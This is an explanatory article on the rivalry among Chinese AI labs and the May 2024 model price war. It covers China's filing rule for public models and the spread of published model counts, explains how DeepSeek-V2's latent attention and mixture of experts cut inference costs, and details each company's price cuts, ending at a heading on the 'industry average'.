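# Domestic rivalry among Chinese AI labs and the 2024 model price war

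## What was the "hundred models war", and who took part?

The "hundred models war" (百模大战) was the Chinese press's name for the rush to release AI language models in the eighteen months before the 2024 price war. Chinese companies, universities and institutes brought out about three hundred models in that time, many of them much alike. The start-up DeepSeek set off the price war in May 2024 with a model priced far below the market. Within about two weeks, ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent had cut what they charged for access to their models or made some of them free.

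A large language model, or model for short, is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce text, code or answers to questions. A lab is a company, or a unit of one, that trains its own large models. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and labs bill by the token, usually quoting a price in yuan per million tokens. Many business customers use a model through an API, a paid connection that lets their own software send requests to the lab's servers. Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference. Each answer uses computing power that the lab must pay for, whereas the lab pays for training before it has sold anything. Some labs also publish open weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download and run the model without using the lab's API.

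### The rush after ChatGPT

The American lab OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The month before, the US government had restricted exports to China of the most powerful chips for training such models. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong et al., 2025) treats the two events as a double shock to Chinese developers. China had had a national AI plan since 2017, and commentators there asked why the breakthrough had happened elsewhere. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, but people there used it anyway, and companies could see that the technology worked and that the home market was open.

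Many Chinese labs also took a shortcut at first by building on Llama and its architecture, since Meta, the owner of Facebook, had published open weights for its Llama models. Baidu, which runs China's best-known search engine, was among the first large companies to present a chatbot, Ernie Bot, on 16 March 2023. More launch events followed that spring. The Chinese business site Yangfan Chuhai remarked that people knew the new models mainly by their grand names, because invitation codes and waiting lists kept many of them from trying the products. By June, parts of the trade press had become more critical. Lin (2023), in *"Chinese-Style" OpenAI's "Crazy" 200 Days*, complained that the Chinese models resembled one another and had got no further than the launch event.

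### Where the phrase came from

The phrase "hundred models war" originated among AI developers and entrepreneurs in about March 2023, according to Colville's *Hundred Model War*, an entry in the China Media Project's dictionary of Chinese political language. One of its earliest appearances is in an interview with the podcast OneMoreAI, in which an unnamed entrepreneur argued that China needed a big model of its own. The entrepreneur expected many to enter and a few strong models to survive ruthless competition.

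The Chinese phrase differs by one character from 百团大战, the name of the Hundred Regiments Offensive of 1940, in which Communist troops under Peng Dehuai attacked the Japanese army. Party history later made the campaign a legend. Colville says only that some people associate the two names, which doesn't establish that one came from the other, though a Chinese reader would almost certainly notice the similarity.

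Newspapers and company executives then made the phrase common. On 3 July 2023 the Shanghai daily Xinmin Evening News used it in the headline of a preview of that year's World Artificial Intelligence Conference, *百模大战”抢滩智慧未来* (2023). In September, at the launch of Tencent's Hunyuan model, Tencent vice president Jiang Jie said that China had more than 130 large language models by July and that "A war of a hundred models has begun," according to TechCentral. The state news agency Xinhua and the *People's Daily* used the phrase approvingly, as a sign that Chinese companies were competing for a large market. At the end of the year, state television put it on its list of the top ten buzzwords of 2023.

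### The companies

Xinmin Weekly (2025) sorted the field as it stood after the 2024 shake-out into three groups: internet giants, new start-ups and older AI companies.

Besides Baidu, the most important participants were three other internet giants: Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud computing company whose models are called Qwen; Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat and a large games business; and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok and its Chinese counterpart Douyin, whose chatbot is Doubao. Huawei, the telecoms equipment maker, also had a family of models, called Pangu. These companies had competed for users and advertising for years before any of them had a chatbot, and the press covered the new products as part of that rivalry. Caixin's *Tencent Unveils Business-Focused AI as Race With China Peers Heats Up* (2023) described Tencent's Hunyuan model as a move against Baidu, Alibaba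 and Huawei, and used ChatGPT as the example of what the technology could do.

The older AI companies had made their names with earlier techniques. iFlytek, a speech recognition specialist, released a model called Spark, and SenseTime, known for image recognition, had a model of its own.

Six of the start-ups became known as "tigers": Zhipu (now called Z.ai), Moonshot AI, MiniMax, Baichuan, StepFun and 01.AI. Z.ai and MiniMax later listed their shares in Hong Kong, while 01.AI turned to building business tools on DeepSeek's models.

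DeepSeek, which was little known in 2023, is hard to place in any such scheme. It is a start-up from Hangzhou, but its money came from High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, and it had no shopping site, messaging app or search engine that could use its models.

### The filing rule

Much of what outsiders know about the size of the field comes from a rule on public release. The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect on 15 August 2023 and apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They do not cover models that a company or university develops and keeps in-house. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing from any provider whose service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", and in practice officials read those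 words to include ordinary chatbots and image generators.

*SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous analyst Bit Wise, describes the approval process using interviews with Chinese lawyers who guide AI companies through it. A company usually begins with an algorithm registration, which dates from 2022 and is largely a formality. If the product is generative and open to the public, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, then requires a separate and much harder large-model filing. The company submits its own test results and gives provincial officials accounts so they can question the model before release. If the officials dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again. No company formally fails, but this can go on for a long time, and the regulator publishes only the successful filings.

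Most of the testing concerns political content. A draft national standard of May 2024 lists 31 risks and requires companies to prepare a keyword blocking list and a bank of 2,000 test questions. The model must refuse more than 95% of the questions it should refuse. Provincial offices often demand more, according to NetEase, a Chinese internet company that sells compliance services. NetEase advises developers to bring at least 5,000 to 10,000 questions and show a refusal rate of 97%, Bit Wise reports in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*.

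Scholars have disagreed over whether to call this process registration or licensing. Licensing seems the better word, since officials can hold a product back until they are satisfied with its answers. The process also delayed the public contest. The first eight approved models, led by Ernie Bot, reached the public only in August 2023, according to MERICS's *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble*. Approvals then came in batches. The fourth batch, in January 2024, covered 14 models, and NDTV's *China Approves Over 40 AI Models For Public Use in 6 Months* lists 01.AI and the phone maker Xiaomi among the recipients. The double procedure was still in force in 2026, according to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*.

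### How many models were there?

Published counts run from 64 to more than 6,000, and most of the spread comes from what people chose to count.

The 2023 figures are counts of announcements. Jiang's 130 agrees with a count by the brokerage CLSA, which The Japan Times reported that September. CLSA counted at least 130 Chinese models, or 40% of the world total, compared with 50% for the United States. In a speech covered in *Chinese tech companies' frenzy over AI large language models* (Deng, 2023), Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, gave totals of 79 models in June and 238 in October. If Li and Jiang were counting the same thing, the total rose from 79 to 130, or by almost two thirds, in about a month. More likely, the two counts were based on different definitions of "large language model".

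The regulator first published its list of approved models on 2 April 2024, and MERICS puts the number approved that year at 117. In May the technology news site 36kr estimated that China had 305 models, of which about 45% had passed the filing process. Bit Wise notes that the rest had not necessarily been rejected, since academic institutions had made 60 of the 305 and some of them may never have intended to put a model online.

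The gap widened in 2025. China Daily's *China tops global AI development with 1,509 large models* (2025) reported that China had 1,509 of the world's 3,755 models, according to a figure from that July's World Artificial Intelligence Conference. Two days later, an official of the internet regulator said that a little over 490 models had completed the filing (quoted in Cui, 2025). The conference figure presumably includes models that were never released to the public, and it may count several sizes or versions of one model separately.

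The largest count comes from Qian's *China's AI Landscape*, which analysed more than 6,000 regulatory records running to November 2025. Most of those records cannot be large models. Qian pooled the large-model filings with registrations of "deep synthesis" algorithms, an older and broader legal category that includes face-swapping apps and the synthetic voices on customer service lines. The regulator's own tally at the start of November 2025 was 611 filed services, plus 306 applications that call somebody else's filed model, according to GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office* (2025). Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, an earlier study of the same registers, found that only 505 of the 3,739 generative tools on record in April 2025 came from the large-model filing. Some products also appear twice. Baidu, for example, registered Ernie once for its consumer app and once for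 its business customers.

Only the filing count is suited to showing a trend, because it comes from one office applying one procedure. It rose from 64 in December 2023 to 302 a year later. By the end of 2025 it had reached 748, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), gives 1,245 filed services by 31 October 2026, and 955 further applications that run on filed models.

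| Date | Count | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | over 130 | models that Chinese developers had announced | TechCentral |
| April 2024 | 117 | models with approval for public release | MERICS |
| May 2024 | 305 | all known models, public or not | Bit Wise |
| December 2024 | 302 | services that had completed the filing | Cui |
| July 2025 | 1,509 | "large models" by the conference's count | China Daily |
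| November 2025 | 611 | services that had completed the filing | GMT8 Press |
| November 2025 | over 6,000 | records of generative tools of all kinds | Qian |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | services that had completed the filing | Cyberspace Administration of China |

Even the filing count is a poor guide to which companies could compete. The register lists model families, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1, two different releases, share one entry. A company's total depends mostly on how many apps and subsidiaries it has. In Trivium China's data, Alibaba had 66 registrations, including a shop assistant chatbot and a tool that writes minutes for video meetings. NetEase had 37, while DeepSeek and Moonshot, by then two of the country's strongest labs, had three each.

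The words "large model" occur in 971 of the registrations, and Trivium China's analyst guessed that most of these were lightly retrained copies of DeepSeek, Qwen or Llama. The guess is plausible because adapting an open-weight model to one trade costs far less than training a model from scratch, and many entries have a similarly narrow purpose, such as the "CivilGPT" that Tongji University's civil engineers filed for their own discipline.

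Local governments also rewarded filing. Qian found dozens of cities paying one-time rewards of 500,000 to 5 million yuan (roughly $70,000 to $700,000) per filing, and Xuhui District in Shanghai raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025. Officials then cited the number of local models as proof of innovation. Some companies wanted to be seen taking part. One entrepreneur told Initium Media in 2024 that with AI being discussed at every industry summit, a company without any would look idle.

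The number of serious rivals was far smaller than the headline figures. Government statisticians reported in March 2024 that about 100 Chinese models were substantial enough to compete with ChatGPT. Colville repeats this figure, but it looks generous. In December 2025, Meinhardt and colleagues counted "more than a dozen" Chinese organisations that release powerful open-weight models. Including labs that do not release their weights, perhaps fifteen or twenty organisations were serious competitors.

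### "We don't need 100 big models"

Robin Li, one of the leading participants in the rush, was also its best-known critic. In Shenzhen on 15 November 2023, Li called the repeated development of base models, the general-purpose models on which other products run, "a huge waste of social resources" and said, "We need 1 million AI-native applications, but we don't need 100 big models." Fortune China's *李彦宏:不断重复开发大模型是极大浪费* (2023) reports that Li compared base models to operating systems, since software developers need only a few to write for. Free Malaysia Today's *Baidu warns China's AI models rush risks wasting resources* (2023) reports that Li had also seen companies and even whole cities buying hardware and stockpiling chips to train their own models. Li repeated the criticism at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2024, saying that the main waste was of computing power.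 This carried some weight because China could no longer freely buy the best chips.

Li was not neutral, because Baidu had an early model, Ernie, to sell, and every company that gave up on training its own was a possible customer. But his complaint about duplication was accurate. Colville notes that many models did much the same things as ChatGPT and that several chatbots had even copied the layout of its web page.

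Defenders of having many models argued that nobody could know in advance which few deserved to survive. State media added that many models would carry the technology into more industries. A defensive motive probably explains more of the proliferation. Trivium China's analyst suspected that companies feared handing an advantage to their peers if they gave up control of the underlying technology. On that view, each company had good reason to build a model that the country as a whole did not need. Li's advice changed little. In April 2025, more than half of all registered tools were still general-purpose or multimedia systems, and there were few signs of consolidation.

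Companies with near-identical products had few ways to stand out, and by mid-2024 they competed mainly on price. On 4 July, *People's Daily Online* renamed the contest the "Hundred Model Price War".

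## How did DeepSeek-V2 cut the cost of running a model?

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V2 on 6 May 2024. It charged 1 yuan per million input tokens, the text a customer sends, and 2 yuan per million output tokens, the text the model writes. DeepSeek's English price list gave $0.14 and $0.28. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, an annotated translation of an interview with DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, puts the cost at a seventh of that of Meta's Llama 3 70B and a seventieth of that of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. A week after the release, Su (2024), in *The ultimate tug-of-war between cache and capacity*, put the price at roughly a hundredth of what competing APIs charged, which overstates the gap with other open-weight models.

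Two design features made the low price possible. Multi-head latent attention shrinks the memory needed for each conversation, and a mixture of experts reduces the arithmetic for each token. DeepSeek described both in the model's paper, *DeepSeek-V2* (2024).

### Why each token costs money

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the machine has to read a lot of data from memory. This data consists of the model's weights, also called parameters, and a record of the conversation so far.

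A model's attention step works out which earlier tokens matter for the next one. In each layer, the model turns every token into a query, a key and a value, all lists of numbers. It compares the newest token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens, weights each earlier token by how well the two match, and adds up the values using those weights. An earlier token's key and value never change, so the model stores them instead of computing them again. This record, called the KV cache, grows with every token.

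Fetching the data takes far longer than the calculation. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, works out that Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip (GPU) of the time, can do about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. Writing a token for a single user takes only about one operation per byte of weights, so more than 99% of the chip's computing power goes unused. Operators therefore process many users' requests together, so that the machine reads the weights once and uses them for everyone's next token. The caches can't be shared this way because each conversation has its own.

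Memory also limits how many users one machine can serve. Su explains that the model's weights take up a fixed amount of memory, and the caches of all current conversations have to fit in the rest. Halving the size of each cache lets about twice as many people use the machine at once, which cuts the cost per token roughly in half as long as memory is still the bottleneck.

### Compressing the keys and values

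In ordinary multi-head attention, each layer makes the comparison many times in parallel, in units called heads, and every head has its own keys and values. The cache for one token then holds

2 × n_h × d_h × l numbers,

where n_h is the number of heads, d_h is the length of each key or value, l is the number of layers, and the 2 stands for one key plus one value. DeepSeek-V2 has 128 heads, keys and values of 128 numbers, and 60 layers. With ordinary attention it would need 2 × 128 × 128 × 60 = 1,966,080 numbers per token, or 3.9 megabytes at the usual two bytes per number. A conversation of 4,000 tokens would fill almost 16 gigabytes, a fifth of an H100's memory.

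Developers were already saving memory with grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values. Llama 3 70B, for example, has 64 heads but only eight sets of keys and values. Raschka notes that this method made models somewhat worse in DeepSeek's tests.

Multi-head latent attention lets each head keep its own keys and values but stores them in compressed form. In each layer, a matrix turns the token's data into one vector of d_c = 512 numbers. Other matrices can restore the keys and values of all 128 heads from that vector, so the cache only has to hold the vector. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by DeepSeek engineers, reports that these matrices are trained together with the rest of the model.

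DeepSeek-V2 can avoid restoring every earlier key for every new token, which would waste much of the gain. If c is the compressed vector, W the matrix that restores a key from it, and q the query, the match between query and key is q · (Wc), which equals (Wᵀq) · c. The model can therefore apply Wᵀ once, to the new query, and compare the result directly with the compressed vectors. It handles the values similarly, adding up the compressed vectors first and restoring only the sum.

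DeepSeek encoded word order with rotary position embedding, a method Su had devised, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on a token's position. The rotation falls between the query and the matrix W and differs for every distance between two tokens, so no single merged matrix works for all distances. Su discussed the problem with DeepSeek's team before the release but admits having had no effective advice. The team tried a different position method, ALiBi, which did significantly worse. It eventually added a separate key of d_h^R = 64 numbers per layer, which carries the position and is shared by all heads.

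The cache for one token is therefore

(d_c + d_h^R) × l = (512 + 64) × 60 = 34,560 numbers,

or 69,120 bytes. Wang and Kantarcioglu (2025), in *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques*, write this as 4.5 × d_h × l, since d_c is four times d_h and d_h^R is half of it. Dividing the ordinary cache by the compressed one leaves 2 × n_h / 4.5 = 256 / 4.5, or about 57. DeepSeek-V2 stores 1.8% of what the same model would store with ordinary attention.

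The tradeoff is more arithmetic, because each head now works with much longer vectors. *GQLA* (2026), which analyses the same attention design in a later DeepSeek model, puts the increase at 3.4 times. But the chips had unused computing capacity. All 128 heads read the same short vector, so the chip does about 240 operations for each byte of cache instead of one, which is close to its full capacity.

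In DeepSeek's tests, models with latent attention scored slightly better than otherwise identical models with ordinary attention. Wang and Kantarcioglu find this surprising because the compressed vector contains less information than full keys and values. They suspect that the separate position key explains the improvement, but note that DeepSeek reported no test of that key alone.

The saving also depends on how an operator divides the work among GPUs. If all eight GPUs in a machine work on the same conversation, latent attention requires each to store a full copy of the compressed vector, while grouped-query attention lets each store just one of eight sets. *GQLA* calculates that each GPU would then hold 1,152 bytes per token per layer with latent attention, but only 640 with grouped-query attention. Operators can avoid the duplication by giving each GPU its own conversations.

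### Using a small part of the network

After the attention step, each layer passes the token through a feed-forward network. These networks hold most of a model's weights, and in a conventional "dense" model, every token uses all of those weights. A mixture-of-experts model splits the feed-forward networks into many smaller ones, called experts, and a router picks a few experts for each token.

DeepSeek-V2 has 160 experts for the router to choose from and two shared experts that process every token, according to the survey *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Large Models* (2024). The router picks six of the 160 for each token, so the model uses only 21 billion of its 236 billion parameters, or 9%, at a time. DeepSeek's previous large model, the dense DeepSeek 67B, used all 67 billion for every token. Zhao and colleagues put training V2 at 155 billion operations per token, compared with 394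 billion for Alibaba's dense Qwen 72B.

The mixture-of-experts design predates DeepSeek. DeepSeek's version uses more and smaller experts than usual, which gives the router more combinations to choose from. Its shared experts hold common knowledge that the others would otherwise each have to learn. If the router sends too many tokens to a few experts, the GPUs that hold them fall behind while the rest wait, so DeepSeek penalised uneven use during training.

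A mixture of experts reduces computation but doesn't save memory. All 236 billion parameters have to stay in memory because the next token may need any of them. When a machine handles hundreds of conversations together, their tokens use nearly all the experts, so the machine has to read nearly all the weights at each step. That is cheap only if many users share the cost, and the small cache helps by leaving memory for more conversations.

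DeepSeek ran V2 on machines with 640 gigabytes of memory across eight H800s, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with US export rules. It stored the weights at one byte each, so they took up 236 gigabytes and left about 400 for the cache. By a rough calculation, at two bytes per number, that is enough for about 1,460 conversations of 4,000 tokens with the compressed cache, compared with 25 with ordinary attention.

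The machine can read its entire memory about 42 times a second, and each read produces one token per user. That limits it to about 61,000 tokens a second for the 1,460 users, or about 1,000 for the 25 users. DeepSeek reported more than 50,000 tokens a second, which is at least physically plausible.

### The comparison with DeepSeek 67B

DeepSeek compared V2 with DeepSeek 67B. The Decoder reported that V2 cost 42.5% less to train, its cache was 93.3% smaller, and its maximum throughput (the number of tokens a machine can generate per second) was 5.76 times as high.

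The training figure is a saving per token. *Cost and Efficiency of DeepSeek* (Costello, 2025), a blog post from a company that sells training software, gives about 300,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens for the 67B model and 173,000 for V2. But V2 was trained on 8.1 trillion tokens and the 67B model on 2 trillion, so total GPU time more than doubled, from about 600,000 hours to 1.4 million. V2 also uses less than a third as many parameters for each token, so the arithmetic per token fell by more than the GPU time did. Sending tokens between experts on different GPUs probably accounts for part of the difference.

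The 93.3% reduction in cache size came from both a new attention design and rounding. The baseline, DeepSeek 67B, already used grouped-query attention, with eight sets of keys and values in each of 95 layers, and stored 2 × 8 × 128 × 95 = 194,560 numbers per token. V2 stores 34,560, or 17.8% as many, so the new design alone would have cut the cache by 82%. When DeepSeek put V2 into service, it also rounded the cached numbers to about 6 bits each instead of 16, which reduced the cache to 6.7% of the baseline (17.8% × 6/16). The ChinaTalk interview says the new design cuts memory use to 5–13%, but that figure is relative to ordinary attention, not to DeepSeek 67B.

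The interview doesn't explain how the 5–13% was calculated. The range is close to the results of a test in the DeepSeek-V2 paper, in which latent attention reduced the cache to 14% of its ordinary size in a small model and 4% in a large one. Even the large test model with ordinary attention stored less than half of the 1.97 million numbers calculated above, presumably because it had fewer heads. The factor of 57 is correct for V2's dimensions, but few designers would have built a model of this size with 128 ordinary attention heads.

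| Baseline | Numbers per token in the baseline | Numbers per token with latent attention | Remaining cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2's own dimensions with ordinary attention | 1,966,080 | 34,560 | 1.8% |
| Large test model with ordinary attention | about 860,000 | about 34,600 | 4% |
| Small test model with ordinary attention | about 111,000 | about 15,600 | 14% |
| DeepSeek 67B, same precision | 194,560 | 34,560 | 17.8% |
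| DeepSeek 67B at 16 bits, V2 at 6 bits | 194,560 | 34,560 | 6.7% |

The best baseline for judging DeepSeek's lead over other labs is a model those labs were running. By Singh's figures, Llama 3 70B caches 327,680 bytes per token, 4.7 times as much as V2. Zhao and colleagues report that V2's successor, DeepSeek-V3, needs about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 328 for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B and 516 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. So the real advantage in cache size was about five- to sevenfold.

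DeepSeek measured the throughput gain using the mix of prompt and answer lengths from its 67B service, which makes the figure more useful than one from a laboratory test. The gain comes from all the changes together, including the one-byte weights and the rounded cache, so it doesn't show how much latent attention contributed.

### What a million tokens cost

Patel and Nishball (2024), in *OpenAI Is Doomed?*, estimate that a machine with eight H800s costs about $15 an hour in China. At DeepSeek-V2's throughput of 50,000 tokens a second, the machine generates 180 million tokens an hour, so a million output tokens cost about 8.3 cents. DeepSeek's list price was 28 cents. At full load the machine would bring in $50.40 an hour, and 70% of that would be gross profit.

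The exact rent makes little difference. heise online's *DeepSeek* reports that DeepSeek assumed $2 per GPU-hour in its V3 paper. At that rate, the machine costs $16 an hour, or 8.9 cents per million tokens.

The cost per token depends heavily on load, because the rent is the same however few customers there are. At 20% load, the machine generates 36 million tokens an hour at a cost of 41.7 cents per million, about 50% more than the list price. DeepSeek would break even at about 30% load.

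| Load | Output tokens per hour | Cost per million | Result at a price of $0.28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 180 million | $0.083 | profit of 70% of revenue |
| 50% | 90 million | $0.167 | profit of 40% |
| 30% | 54 million | $0.278 | about zero |
| 20% | 36 million | $0.417 | loss of 49% |

By the same calculation, a million output tokens from DeepSeek 67B, which lacked the new design, cost 48 cents even at the model's maximum throughput of about 8,700 tokens a second. DeepSeek would have lost money selling them for 28 cents.

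These figures cover only output tokens, but including input tokens hardly changes the result. DeepSeek reported that a machine can process more than 100,000 input tokens a second, twice as fast as it generates output, and DeepSeek charged half as much per input token. A machine processing only input would also bring in $50.40 an hour at full load, so the break-even point stays at about 30% whatever the mix of input and output.

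DeepSeek did not publish its server load for May 2024. Patel and Nishball thought there was "plenty of room" for profit even with imperfectly used servers, which is true if the load was above 30%. Liang told the interviewer that the price left a small margin above cost. If that margin was 10% of revenue and rent was the only cost, the load would have been about 33%. Including staff and other costs would raise that estimate.

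The best evidence on load comes from early 2025 and concerns later models. DeepSeek disclosed that it was using an average of 1,814 H800s over a day and 2,224 at the peak, according to Lee in *Are frontier labs making 80+% gross margins on LLM inference?*. The number of GPUs evidently rose and fell with demand. A lab that trains its own models can use spare machines for research in quiet hours, so idle capacity costs it less than the table suggests. But the GPU counts don't show how busy each machine was.

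Latent attention also works best on busy machines. Red Hat, a software company, reported that latent attention did well in vLLM, a free program for running models, when there were many simultaneous requests. With few requests, ordinary attention produced the first token of an answer sooner. DeepSeek therefore needed a lot of traffic to get the full benefit of its design, and a low price was one way to attract it.

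### What rivals could copy

Very little of the design was secret. The paper gives the formulas and dimensions, and V2 was an open-weight model. Liang said in the interview that DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing, and that copying a technology takes time and money even when there are no secrets. At DeepSeek itself, a team had spent months getting latent attention to work after one young researcher came up with the idea.

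Rivals could adopt some of DeepSeek-V2's techniques quickly. Other labs already used mixtures of experts, including the French lab Mistral in its Mixtral models, and a company can round an existing model's weights and caches to fewer bits without training a new model.

Latent attention was harder to adopt because a model normally learns its compressing matrices during its original training. A company that wanted it had to either wait for its next model or convert an old one. In February 2025, outside researchers published a conversion method in *Towards Economical Inference*. DeepSeek's system for serving customers also affects the cost, but the company kept it largely private until describing it in early 2025.

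The best-known Chinese adopter of latent attention, Moonshot's Kimi K2, came out in July 2025, fourteen months after V2. Raschka also lists Zhipu's GLM-5 and Ling 2.5 from China, Mistral Large 3 from France and Sarvam 105B from India. The delay also had technical reasons. Latent attention is more complicated to build and serve than grouped-query attention, and Raschka has heard from colleagues that it only works well in models above roughly 100 billion parameters. Sarvam seems to have reached a similar conclusion, because it used grouped-query attention in its 30B model and latent attention in its 105B one. DeepSeek kept shrinking the cache, which was still the main subject of *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

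Training a new large model takes months, so the companies that cut their prices within two weeks of V2's release can't have done so by copying V2's attention design. Liang believed that the large companies' costs were much higher than DeepSeek's and said he had never expected any of them to follow at a loss.

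## Who cut prices in May 2024, by how much, and on which models?

Between 6 and 22 May 2024, seven of China's best-known AI companies announced very low prices or free access for some of their models. In order of announcement, they were DeepSeek, Zhipu, ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu, iFlytek and Tencent. Advertised cuts reached 97%, and ByteDance said its price was 99% below the industry average. But the free models were mostly small, several of the largest cuts applied only to input tokens, and some flagship models did not get cheaper.

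### From 6 to 22 May

Zhipu was the first to react to DeepSeek-V2, cutting the price of GLM-3-Turbo, an entry-level model, from 5 yuan to 1 yuan per million tokens. KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China* dates the cut to 11 May, five days after DeepSeek's release, while *Baidu Follows Alibaba's Steep LLM Price Cut* (Chen and Zheng, 2024) gives 13 May. Mianbi, another start-up, also announced cuts around this time, according to Wallstreetcn's *Alibaba Cloud triggers a fierce battle* (2024).

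On 15 May ByteDance's cloud unit, Volcano Engine, launched nine Doubao models for business customers. Its main model, Doubao Pro, cost 0.8 yuan per million input tokens. This was a launch price rather than a cut. ByteDance had spent about a year testing the models internally and with selected partners, as the South China Morning Post's *TikTok owner ByteDance launches low-cost Doubao AI models for enterprises* (2024) reports.

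Alibaba responded on 21 May by cutting the prices of nine Qwen models at an AI summit in Wuhan, according to Le's *Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance heat up price war in China's AI market*. The largest cut was to Qwen-Long, a model for very long documents, whose input price fell from 20 yuan to 0.5, below Doubao Pro's. About four hours later, Baidu made its Ernie Speed and Ernie Lite models free for all business users. iFlytek announced cuts on 22 May, and Tencent followed within hours.

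The table gives prices in yuan per million tokens, with input first and output second, though companies usually quoted them per thousand tokens. The old prices for Qwen-Max match a list compiled on 17 May by 53AI (2024), a company that helps businesses install AI models. Futu News' *Tencent's big deal join the war* gives Tencent's old and new prices.

| Date | Company | Model | Old price | New price | Conditions |
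|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May | DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V2 | new model | 1 / 2 | up to 32,000 tokens at a time |
| 11 May | Zhipu | GLM-3-Turbo | 5 | 1 / 1 | entry-level model |
| 15 May | ByteDance | Doubao Pro 32k | new on the market | 0.8 / 2 | up to 32,000 tokens at a time |
| 15 May | ByteDance | Doubao Pro 128k | new on the market | 5 / 9 | up to 128,000 tokens at a time |
| 15 May | ByteDance | Doubao Lite 32k | new on the market | 0.3 / 0.6 | light model |
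| 21 May | Alibaba | Qwen-Long | input 20 | input 0.5 | up to 10 million tokens at a time |
| 21 May (probably) | Alibaba | Qwen-Max | 120 / 120 | 40 / 120 | output price unchanged |
| 21 May | Baidu | Ernie Speed, Ernie Lite | paid | free | business users; related cloud services still cost money |
| 22 May | iFlytek | Spark Lite | paid | free | light model |
| 22 May | iFlytek | Spark 3.5 Max | uncertain | from 21 | lowest available rate |
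| 22 May | Tencent | Hunyuan-lite | 8 / 8 | free | light model |
| 22 May | Tencent | Hunyuan-standard | 10 / 10 | 4.5 / 5 | |
| 22 May | Tencent | Hunyuan-standard-256k | 120 / 120 | 15 / 60 | version for long texts |
| 22 May | Tencent | Hunyuan-pro | 100 / 100 | 30 / 100 | output price unchanged |

Alibaba Cloud's price list gives 40 yuan for input and 120 for output for the April 2024 version of Qwen-Max, but doesn't include the date the input price changed. The most likely date is 21 May, when Alibaba Cloud announced its price cuts, because Qwen-Max still cost 120 yuan for both input and output on 17 May.

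53AI gives the old price of iFlytek's top model as 240 yuan, twice that of any other Chinese model on its list. This may be a misplaced decimal point, because iFlytek quotes prices per 10,000 tokens and most of its competitors quote them per 1,000. If the old price was 24 yuan, iFlytek cut it by only an eighth.

### Light models and flagships

Some reports overstated the importance of the free models. *Tencent, iFlytek Join China's LLM Price War* (Zheng, 2024) called Ernie Speed and Ernie Lite Baidu's "two flagship" models, but Baidu described Ernie Lite as a lightweight model suited to low-power chips, according to Pandaily's *Baidu Announces Two Main Large Models Will Be Available for Free*. The free offer excluded Baidu's most capable model, Ernie 4.0, which cost 120 yuan per million tokens, and Ernie 3.5, which cost 12 yuan.

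Zhipu also cut the price of its entry-level model but not of its stronger model, GLM-4. GLM-4 still cost 100 yuan, a hundred times the entry-level model's new price. CCID, a research institute under China's industry ministry, noted in a 2024 analysis for the magazine *Digital Economy* that the free models were mainly lightweight and that Zhipu had not changed the prices of its business-grade models.

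Tencent changed the prices of its whole range. It made Hunyuan-lite free and announced plans to raise the amount of text the model could handle from 4,000 tokens to 256,000. Deng notes in *Tencent is latest Chinese tech giant to enter LLM price war* that the 70% price cut for Hunyuan-pro, Tencent's largest model, applied only to input. The price of the ordinary version of Hunyuan-standard fell by 55% for input and 50% for output. The cuts of almost 88% and 50% that Zheng reports for Hunyuan-standard apply to the version for long texts.

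ByteDance and DeepSeek were the only companies on the list to offer their main general-purpose models at about 1 yuan for input and 2 yuan for output. Alibaba is a less clear case because it announced Qwen-Long as a main model with the abilities of GPT-4, but its top model, Qwen-Max, remained far more expensive.

### Input, output and other charges

How much a customer saved depended on how they used the model. A customer who sent Hunyuan-pro a million tokens and received a million back paid 200 yuan before the cut and 130 after it, a saving of 35%, or half the advertised figure. The same usage on Qwen-Max cost 240 yuan before its cut and 160 after, a saving of a third.

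Customers who sent long documents and received short answers saved more. With ten input tokens for every output token, the Hunyuan-pro bill fell by 64%. Summarising reports and searching contracts fit this pattern, but a program that writes articles or code may produce more text than it reads.

The price of ByteDance's Doubao Pro also depended on how many tokens each version could handle at a time. The 0.8 yuan per million tokens that Lim (2024) gives in *The race to lead China's AI sector heats up* for the "top-of-the-line Doubao Pro" was the price of the version limited to 32,000 tokens. The 128,000-token version cost about six times as much for input and four and a half times as much for output.

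CCID notes that the cuts covered ordinary use of the models but left prices unchanged for training, deployment and fine-tuning, which means adapting an existing model with a customer's own examples. Businesses that used the free models on Baidu's Qianfan platform still had to pay for fine-tuning, deployment, evaluation, data management and plug-ins.

Several companies also gave new customers a free allowance. Zhipu's was 25 million tokens, worth 25 yuan at the new price of its entry-level model. That was enough for a developer to try the service, but it saved little money for a business with many users.

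### What was the "industry average"?

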